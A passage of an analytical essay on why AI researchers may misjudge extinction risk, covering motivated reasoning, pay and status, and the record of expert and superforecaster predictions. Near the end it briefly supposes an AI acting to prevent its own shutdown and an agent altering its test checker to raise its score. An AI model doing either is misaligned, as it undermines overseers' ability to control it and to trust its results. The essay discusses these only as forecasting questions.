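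Another argument for racing is more altruistic. Suppose a company places no value on being ahead but believes it is more careful than its rival, so that the risk would rise from 10% to 12% if it dropped back. It would then score 90 by racing and 88 by slowing down. Coxon describes Anthropic in roughly this way, saying that people there believe nobody else will act responsibly. The belief may be correct, but the staff of every company can hold it about themselves, and they can't all be right. It is also a very convenient belief for someone who enjoys the work and earns a large salary from it.

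### How a wish affects a judgement

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish for a conclusion influences how they seek and weigh evidence. The person needn't be lying, or even aware of it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how this can happen.

In one experiment, pairs of people read the same file on a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they negotiated a settlement with real money at stake. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus if the prediction was accurate. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others afterwards.

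When people knew their roles before reading, those playing the motorcyclist predicted awards that were on average $18,555 higher than the predictions of those playing the driver. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was only $6,936:

1 − 6,936 / 18,555 ≈ 0.63

The gap was about 63% smaller when people read the evidence before learning which side they were on. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them after reading.

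The experimenters assigned the roles, so the gap can't be explained by people who sympathised with injured motorcyclists choosing to play one. Everybody had the same interests by the time they made a prediction, so the difference in timing shows that much of the bias entered while people were reading, when those who knew their role presumably paid more attention to whatever helped their side.

An engineer who joins an AI company before hearing the arguments about extinction is like someone assigned a side in a dispute before reading the case file. If motivated reasoning is at work, that engineer should give a lower estimate of the risk than an equally well-paid colleague who studied the arguments before joining. Under the "idiot savant" hypothesis, there is no reason for the order to matter. The comparison would need care, though, because some people who found the arguments convincing early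 on will have refused to work on AI.

The experiment involved about an hour of role-play for small sums. A career in AI can last decades and involve millions of dollars, which gives people more to protect but also more time to meet colleagues who disagree with them.

### Nuclear waste and modified crops

*Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants.

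The differences between fields fit the training version of the hypothesis. The differences between employers remain among scientists from the same field, so training explains them less well than motivated reasoning does. But scientists choose their employers, and one who is frightened of nuclear waste may not apply to a laboratory that handles it. A survey that questions people only once can't distinguish this self-selection from an effect of the job on their opinions.

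Valborg Kvakkestad and colleagues found a similar mixture in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007). They interviewed 62 scientists, most of whom fell into two groups. One group was moderately negative about genetically modified crops and emphasised how much is unknown about them. The other was positive and saw no risks unique to them. Every scientist employed in the industry was in the positive group, and no ecologist was.

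Neither study can show which scientists judged the risk correctly. Ecologists may have noticed real dangers that plant breeders overlooked, or they may have been too quick to see ecological disruption. Still, both studies suggest that views of risk can vary with training and with employment, so a finding that AI engineers worry less than other people wouldn't by itself favour the hypothesis over an explanation based on incentives. Either explanation could also explain why Field's small industry group was slightly more likely than the academics to call AI risks overstated.

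### Pay and equity

Employees of AI companies often receive part of their pay as shares that become theirs only after they have stayed for some time. If this money affects their judgement, their estimates of AI's risks should fall as they have more to lose, and rise after they sell the shares or leave. A lack of imagination wouldn't cause their estimates to change in this way.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, so his warning could cost him money there too. According to the same report, most people who had left large AI companies over such worries stayed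 for years and cashed out first. That suggests money influences when people speak out, but they may have had the same worries all along.

It is less clear that money stops people from seeing the danger. Amodei signed the letter, and as a co-founder of Anthropic he presumably has far more to lose than an ordinary engineer. Hubinger works there and gives a figure above 10%. If a financial stake could keep people from seeing the risk, these two should be among the last to acknowledge it. The stake might still lower their estimates somewhat. Irving, who has left the companies he worked for, says about 50%, and Nanda, who still works at one, says at least 10%, but they are only two people and differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't support a conclusion.

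The wish to escape a "permanent underclass" is an unusual financial motive because it gets stronger the more powerful someone expects AI to be. A researcher who expected AI to stall would have no reason to hurry to get rich before it took everyone's job. So at least one of the financial motives Sun found depends on being able to imagine a drastic future.

### Status and promotion

Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, suggesting a passive pessimist who would have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution. Ambitious people get more admiration for founding a company that promises to automate all human labour. Sun thinks this mainly affects what impressionable young people choose to work on. She considers technical safety research better protected from this stigma, partly because famous pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

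Researchers who play down the risk to protect their standing should sound more worried in private than in public, while those who can't picture the danger should sound the same in both. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, and that he has heard the same people express fear privately. This is one man's account of conversations nobody can check, but such evidence would favour the status explanation over the "idiot savant" hypothesis. When the letter launched, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have feared for their careers, though some people just don't want strangers to find their names online.

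The opinions that bring status vary between workplaces. Coxon said that his colleagues at Anthropic talked of the "endgame" and of "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A newcomer who scoffs at extinction may not fit in at an office where people talk like that. If status shapes opinions, researchers who change companies should gradually adopt their new colleagues' views, whether that makes them more or less worried about AI, even though their schooling and any autistic traits stay the same.

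### Identity as a scientist

Even with little money or status at stake, some people would find it painful to conclude that their work is dangerous. Michael Nielsen, who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote a book about neural networks, describes the experience in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024). Science was a core part of his identity, bound up with his curiosity and imagination. When he began to think that AI, and perhaps science in general, might lead to catastrophe, he found the conflict "sometimes gut-wrenching". He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI and taking his book offline.

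Protecting an identity could lead people to discount the risk even after they have retired, sold their shares and stopped caring about promotion. It should affect those who think of themselves as scientists more than equally technical people who regard the work as just a job. The training version predicts no such difference between two people with the same education and experience. Nielsen's history shows that people can overcome this pressure, since he took the danger seriously despite it. But people who resisted taking the danger seriously would be unlikely to write essays about having done so.

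Nielsen is cautious about attributing motivated reasoning to others. He mentions the programmer John Carmack, who refused to consider whether science might discover what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for an ordinary person to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen thinks Carmack is too thoughtful and honest for motivated reasoning to be the likely cause. He suspects that thousands of hours of expert training give people in different fields different intuitions, and that economists, for instance, have less feeling than physicists or chemists for how much hidden potential there is in the physical world.

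This is close to the training version, but it would make some kinds of technical education an advantage. Nielsen discusses a famous misjudgement by Admiral William Leahy, who told the US president that the atomic bomb would never go off and said that he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen considers Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, both imaginative and technically competent, although people sometimes cite him as a man without imagination. On this account, Leahy needed more specialised knowledge, because without the new nuclear physics it would have seemed obviously impossible for two small lumps of metal to destroy a city.

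### Rewards for raising the alarm

Incentives can also push people to exaggerate the danger, as the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. A company that trains large models can use fear of AI to argue for regulations that burden its competitors, especially those that release their models openly. Entrepreneurs can attract investors by suggesting that anything capable of destroying the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also bring attention and let a company present its own product as the safe one.

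Ng has watched people begin with mild statements, receive praise for them and become more alarmist. He thinks some then keep going to stay consistent with what they said before. Motivated reasoning about safety works the same way, except that people are rewarded for playing down the risks. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at the time. Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt, and giving up his shares makes his denial more credible, but it is much weaker evidence about the motives of executives who warn of extinction and keep theirs.

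Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind telling viewers of her Palisade interview to distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her. But it isn't obvious which way her salary might bias her. Her employer might benefit if people think its technology is immensely powerful, but it might suffer if they think the technology is too dangerous to allow.

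Some of the alarm may also predate the evidence for it. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), the security entrepreneur Zack Korman recalls being at Oxford when the fear of extinction by AI took shape there among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks too many people now interpret every event through a story they have been telling for over a decade. Broad and Metz add that many leading researchers consider the fears wildly overblown and scientists outside Silicon Valley tend to see the threat very differently.

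Korman's point is awkward for both sides. People who formed their opinion before they had a job in AI can't have formed it to please an employer, so in that respect they resemble the participants who read the lawsuit before learning their roles. But they may since have built careers and friendships around the opinion, which would give them as much reason to protect it as an engineer has to protect a belief that the product is safe.

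The insiders who speak publicly are also a poor sample of their colleagues. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, and it says those who agreed mostly had something to say. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12, and safety staff were over-represented. The letter has the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody knows what the employees who didn't sign were thinking. These sources show that some gifted engineers see the danger and keep building. Broader surveys such as AI Impacts' are a better guide to how many do, although they include few people from these companies.

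Ng warns that the motives behind a person's actions are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about policies on their merits. That is sensible in a debate, because an argument may be sound even if the person making it gets rich from it. But the "idiot savant" hypothesis already explains opinions by their causes, so anyone who offers it has to weigh it against other possible causes.

### How to tell the explanations apart

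The most direct test would be to ask the same researchers for their estimates of AI risk before and after they leave an AI company. Those who resign in protest would be unsuitable because they were already worried, so it would be better to study people laid off in a round of cuts, whose opinions didn't cause them to leave.

The researchers would also need to question colleagues who stayed, because news about AI can change everyone's mind. Suppose the average estimate rises from 10% to 16% among those who left and from 10% to 12% among those who stayed. The effect of leaving would then be:

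(16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 percentage points

A rise of that size would suggest that the job had been keeping estimates low, since a lack of imagination should persist after someone is laid off. If estimates fell after people left, Ng's incentives would be the better explanation. But people who lost their jobs might be angry with their former employer, so the survey should also ask about something unrelated to AI risk, such as the quality of the company's products, to see whether they had become more negative about everything.

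The study could also compare employees' answers shortly before and shortly after a large block of their shares vests, since vesting dates depend mostly on when a person joined. Another test would be to have employees rate the danger of their own company's models and of a rival's models of similar ability. An engineer who can't imagine what an AI might pursue should be equally untroubled by both, while one with a stake in the company's success should find the rival's more dangerous.

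None of these tests would detect people who had no reason to discount the danger but had never been able to picture it. An interviewer could look for them by offering a prize for the most convincing account of how an advanced AI might cause a disaster, with judges who don't know the contestants' opinions. Researchers who discount the risk because of their jobs should be able to write a good account and still call it very unlikely. If the hypothesis is correct, many unworried researchers would write a poor one despite the prize.

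## Overconfidence and the limits of expert forecasts

Experts of every temperament forecast badly when they rarely find out whether they were right, so even an imaginative engineer with no stake in the answer could misjudge AI. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and chess players who keep overlooking better moves lose games, but someone who predicts what a superhuman AI will do in 2060 may wait decades to be corrected. If this lack of feedback is the main reason researchers misjudge AI, they are making the same mistake as investors and diplomats, and a different education or personality wouldn't have prevented it.

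### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. Suppose she makes 50 predictions and gives each a 90% chance of coming true. If 45 come true, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 35 do, she is overconfident, because events she called 90% likely happened 70% of the time.

A person can be calibrated and still be no use. Take ten elections, of which the government wins five. Ann gives the government a 50% chance every time, so she is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. Ben gives it 80% in five elections, of which it wins four, and 20% in the other five, of which it wins one. He is calibrated too, but he can also tell likely winners from likely losers, an ability known as discrimination. The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the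 event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better:

Ann: 0.5² = 0.25

Ben: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

A single forecast of human extinction is almost impossible to score in this way. If humanity is still here in 2100, a researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance may have been right, and so may a colleague who said 0.1%. Evidence of accuracy has to come from forecasts that similar people have made about events with known outcomes.

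### Twenty years of political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected the best-known record of this kind for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, says a question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. By 2003 Tetlock had more than 82,000 predictions. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives 28,000, probably because it counts each question once; counting all three outcomes would make 84,000.

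In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said his major finding was that experts were seriously overconfident. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowing a subject increased the experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Their forecasts were less accurate than a simple rule that the recent past will continue, and much less accurate than more sophisticated statistical models.

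The experts who did better differed from the rest in how they reasoned. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it to every subject, while foxes know many small things, piece together conflicting information, remember their past mistakes and change their minds more readily. The foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* mentions that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used "although" and "but".

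A hedgehog resembles the specialist in the training version of the hypothesis. Agre was a hedgehog when he turned every theory of learning into movement around a lattice. But Tetlock's distinction is about style of reasoning, and people can have either style with or without technical skill. For example, a historian who explains every war by trade routes is a hedgehog, and an engineer who distrusts her own models and reads widely is a fox.

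The training explanation predicts that AI researchers will overlook the danger, whereas hedgehogs can be wrong in either direction, depending on their one big idea. Someone who thinks every technological craze ends in disappointment will probably be too calm about AI, while someone who thinks the more intelligent species always wins may be too alarmed. However, Tetlock's experts forecast politics and economics, and nobody seems to have classified AI researchers as hedgehogs or foxes.

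### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist staying in London, read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next day. He later recalled that it annoyed him, and that he was still thinking about it on a walk when he conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

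A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be:

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons

That is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, and each doubling takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the methods he had. His laboratory had split atoms by firing protons at them. Each successful hit released energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it produced. But James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in the same laboratory the year before, and Rutherford, who knew about neutrons as early as anyone, didn't see what they might make possible.

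Rutherford and Szilard were both gifted physicists, so technical gifts can't explain why they disagreed. The story gives some support to the training version of the hypothesis. Rutherford was the leading specialist, while Szilard had started out in engineering and moved between subjects all his life. In 1932 Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, which describes a war fought with atomic bombs. Fiction may have prepared him to take the consequences seriously, but it couldn't have given him the mechanism, which required knowledge of physics that Wells didn't have.

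People also tell this story because Szilard turned out to be right. He didn't know which element would work and spent years on the wrong candidates, until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. If no suitable element had existed, Rutherford's remark would now look sensible. A careful physicist in 1933 might have given atomic power within ten years a 5% chance, and the first reactor, in 1942, wouldn't have proved that estimate wrong. Rutherford's mistake was to sound certain. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject, so he may not have felt certain.

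The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken predictions into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, forecasters have the relevant facts but won't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, the vital fact is still undiscovered, and forecasters don't allow for the possibility that it exists. Clarke gave Rutherford as an example of the second. The example fits if the vital fact was that uranium splits, which was not yet known, but it fits less well if the vital fact was the neutron, which had already been discovered.

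Clarke uses "imagination" to mean leaving room for facts nobody has found yet, such as emergent misalignment before researchers stumbled on it, which has little to do with understanding other minds. Much of the dismissal of AI risk looks more like a failure of nerve, in which people have the relevant facts but don't accept the conclusion. Russell mentions a report by AI100, a long-term study of AI, that claimed superhuman robots were probably not possible. He found this as odd as if leading cancer biologists had announced that they'd always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, a wish to defend the field against what felt like an attack. Krueger also had the facts he needed, but he assumed that his colleagues had answered the arguments he knew.

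However, refusing to follow an argument to its conclusion isn't always a failure. Tetlock's hedgehogs followed their big ideas to their conclusions and forecast worse than his foxes as a result. To the person who has it, a failure of nerve probably feels much like a fox's healthy suspicion of grand theories.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and "superforecasters", who had a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others.

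A summary by Hadshar and the institute gives the median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the people closest to the technology will be the least worried. But there were only about 30 AI experts, and they can't have been typical of the field. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. AI Impacts' surveys are a better guide to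 what ordinary researchers think.

The institute couldn't wait for the answers to questions about the years after 2030, so it paid participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. The fifth who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, with a median of 0.24% among experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. If people who understand other minds are better at seeing the danger, the best predictors of others' answers should have given higher estimates. But these top groups included only five experts and sixteen superforecasters. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they are a small community who had been discussing forecasts together for years.

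All such estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. One reader pointed to a passage in the full report on members of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could move a median from 5% to well below 1%.

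### How the short-range forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Several of the 38 were about progress in AI, and four of those used benchmarks, which are tests of what AI can do. For each of the four, the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

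| What AI systems did | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who held the superforecasters' four probabilities and thought the outcomes were independent would have expected all four together about once in 32,000 tries:

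0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all of them occurring. They weren't independent, because better language models improved all the scores at once. In a sense, each group made one big mistake rather than four, though the superforecasters' mistake was still bigger.

The climate questions give reason to doubt that the experts' accuracy about AI came from foresight. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Experts may simply be optimistic about whatever technology they know best.

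Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet the typical participant, like Tetlock's experts, was no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change or a continuation of the current trend. Participants' accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-term risks. A good record of forecasting benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

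Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contests of 2021 to 2023 showed that progress on benchmarks was exceeding expectations. Later writers disagree about whose forecasts were worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts underpredicted even more than professional forecasters, but in the remark it quotes, Steinhardt says only that progress exceeded the forecasters' expectations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a more detailed account, which fits the 2022 tournament better. In it, superforecasters on the Hypermind platform missed by the widest margin, and machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year.

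### Recent forecasts are still too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, together with superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

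The example looks more dramatic than it is. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had each solved just one problem, but together they had solved three.

A second forecast, made in the spring of 2026, followed the same pattern. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview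 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In the same survey, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The panel underestimated short-range progress, so these dates may be too late. But its definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster could underestimate progress on coding tests and still be right about how long the last few occupations will take.

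Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, that AI experts had done better but, like him, had still predicted progress that was too slow, and that most company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. When these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

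According to the hypothesis, the company leaders are among those with poor foresight, but they have had the best record of forecasting the speed of AI progress. Some of this may be luck, since they have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, and anyone who always promises it will look right when progress is fast. They can also see unreleased models and help decide which models are released and when. Still, if narrowness makes them poor forecasters, the effect hasn't appeared in the forecasts that are easiest to check.

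### Why the two sides didn't converge

Few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method in April and May 2023. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11 participants. Those concerned about AI risk were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a journal article on the limits of the method, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

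Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

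The sceptics knew the arguments, since each side could summarise the other's well. A critic who doubts AI engineers' imagination would want to set them a similar test, and these mostly non-technical sceptics passed it and stayed unworried. Both groups also expected AI to keep advancing, giving a probability of about 90% that by 2100 it would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

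The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, and expected something similar when a more capable kind of agent appeared. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They also distrusted arguments with many steps, and said demonstrations would impress them more. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. However, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

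Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation for the similar stalemate in the tournament. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. But the same pattern would appear if those participants were right, because someone who expects the danger to begin only when AI is far more capable than people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years.

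Personality may matter too, although not in the way the cognitive-style version proposes. The sceptics tended to meet deadlines and answer emails promptly. Early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes imaginativeness and an interest in new ideas, but the institute didn't measure it. If the guess is right, people who worry about AI are more imaginative than those who don't, but most of the less imaginative people in the study would be generalists with no part in building AI. Openness could also make people too willing to believe an exciting argument.

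### Speed and goals

Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which is a claim about how soon it will arrive. LeCun's view that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in concerns its goals. Rapid progress since 2019 has made Ng's comparison much weaker but has not weakened LeCun's claim, because a system can arrive early and still do as it is told. Someone could also expect AGI in 2100 and describe its likely goals correctly.

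Persuading everyone that AGI will exist by 2070 would make superforecasters more worried about extinction from AI, but it would not bring them into agreement with the experts. Among participants in the 2022 tournament who answered a follow-up survey, the superforecasters had given extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%, and the experts 2%. Asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, they gave 1% and 6%. The ratio between the two groups' figures fell from about nine to six, but the gap grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. The comparison is rough because the second question defined extinction less exactly.

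The remaining gap is only partly about how people imagine an AI's motives. In the adversarial collaboration, the main sources of disagreement included how commonly AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, but also whether killing every human would remain difficult and how well society would respond.

In the tournament teams' written arguments, some participants said AI systems would have no ill intent, or might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Others replied that a system might act early to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that people need while maximising its reward. The argument about ill intent assumes that an AI would need malice to be dangerous, a mistake Russell attributes to LeCun and Pinker. The teams mixed experts with superforecasters, so we can't tell from the published summary which group made this mistake more often.

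Nobody has scored those arguments, because none of the questions resolved so far depended on them. The AI questions among them were about benchmarks and other signs of progress. A forecaster could get every one right by extending a trend, without any idea of what goals an AI might pursue.

Forecasts about an AI's goals can be scored if they concern its behaviour in a specified test. Before a developer runs an agent that must maximise its score on programming problems, for example, forecasters could estimate how often it will alter the checker, and those estimates could be given Brier scores, as election forecasts are. The adversarial collaboration's closest question to this was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. This was among the most informative questions the participants could devise, but they expected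 the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The question is also mostly about what an AI can do, which is only half of what the hypothesis claims engineers fail to foresee.

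## When the same charge is made against people who fear AI

People who think the danger of AI is exaggerated also explain their opponents' views psychologically. Pinker and Shermer have accused those who fear AI of projecting male ambition onto machines. Other critics blame the business culture of Silicon Valley, the vanity of clever people, or the effect of working in the AI industry. Some even point to the same narrowness that, according to the "idiot savant" hypothesis, leads people to underestimate the danger.

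### Companies that behave like the imagined AI

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News, discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries, redesigns itself to do it better, and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang asks why technologists take this seriously when most people find it absurd, and answers that they recognise the behaviour from their own companies. Start-ups want to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors. The strawberry AI lacks what Chiang calls "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability, but he thinks capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

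Chiang writes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He concludes that the fears are probably genuine, but that they reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. If the fears were a trick to distract the public from how technology companies use its data, he would expect the loudest warnings to come from Mark Zuckerberg, who was fairly complacent about AI.

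Zuckerberg is a problem for this explanation too. Chiang cites Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", as an example of the ruthless attitude. If running a company with that attitude made people afraid of a ruthless AI, Zuckerberg should have been among the most frightened.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to this charge on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that companies resemble the imagined AI, since both pursue a goal that leaves out most of what people value. But fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes that they will never exist. He also thinks anyone can find such resemblances. As a parody, he suggests that star physicists like Einstein invented black holes in their own image, because they draw money away from the humanities. The theory also began outside Silicon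 Valley, with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time.

Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. Most of the essay is about capitalism, but Chiang also denied that the fears point to a real threat, which requires an argument about AI. He argues that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. Bostrom would answer that it might realise this and not care. Chiang's description of companies makes Bostrom's answer more believable, because he thinks they keep doing harm even though the people in charge are capable of seeing it.

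Someone can also share Chiang's view of capitalism and still fear AI. A cover story for the left-wing magazine Jacobin, which appears on the Effective Altruism Forum as *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, suggests that the New York Stock Exchange might be easier to unplug than a superintelligent AI. Chiang has since argued about the technology directly, and whether he is right does not depend on what Silicon Valley is like. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's case against an "intelligence explosion", in which programs would endlessly design better versions of themselves.

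### An idea that appeals to clever people

In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asks why so many believers in AI risk are "freakishly smart". He suspects that the idea flatters them. He says it gives atheists a god they can build themselves and four routes to immortality, and makes programmers the heroes who save the universe. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), the writer Venkatesh Rao similarly argues that clever people overestimate the cosmic importance of cleverness. Boing Boing summarised Cegłowski's talk for new readers in June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

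Cegłowski compares people who fear AI to nine-year-olds in a tent who see their own shadows on the canvas and think there is a monster outside. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a similar image to argue the opposite in a 2025 speech. As a child he was afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be a pile of clothes or a lampshade when he put the light on. With AI, he said, people have put the light on and found real creatures, but neither his story nor Cegłowski's is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

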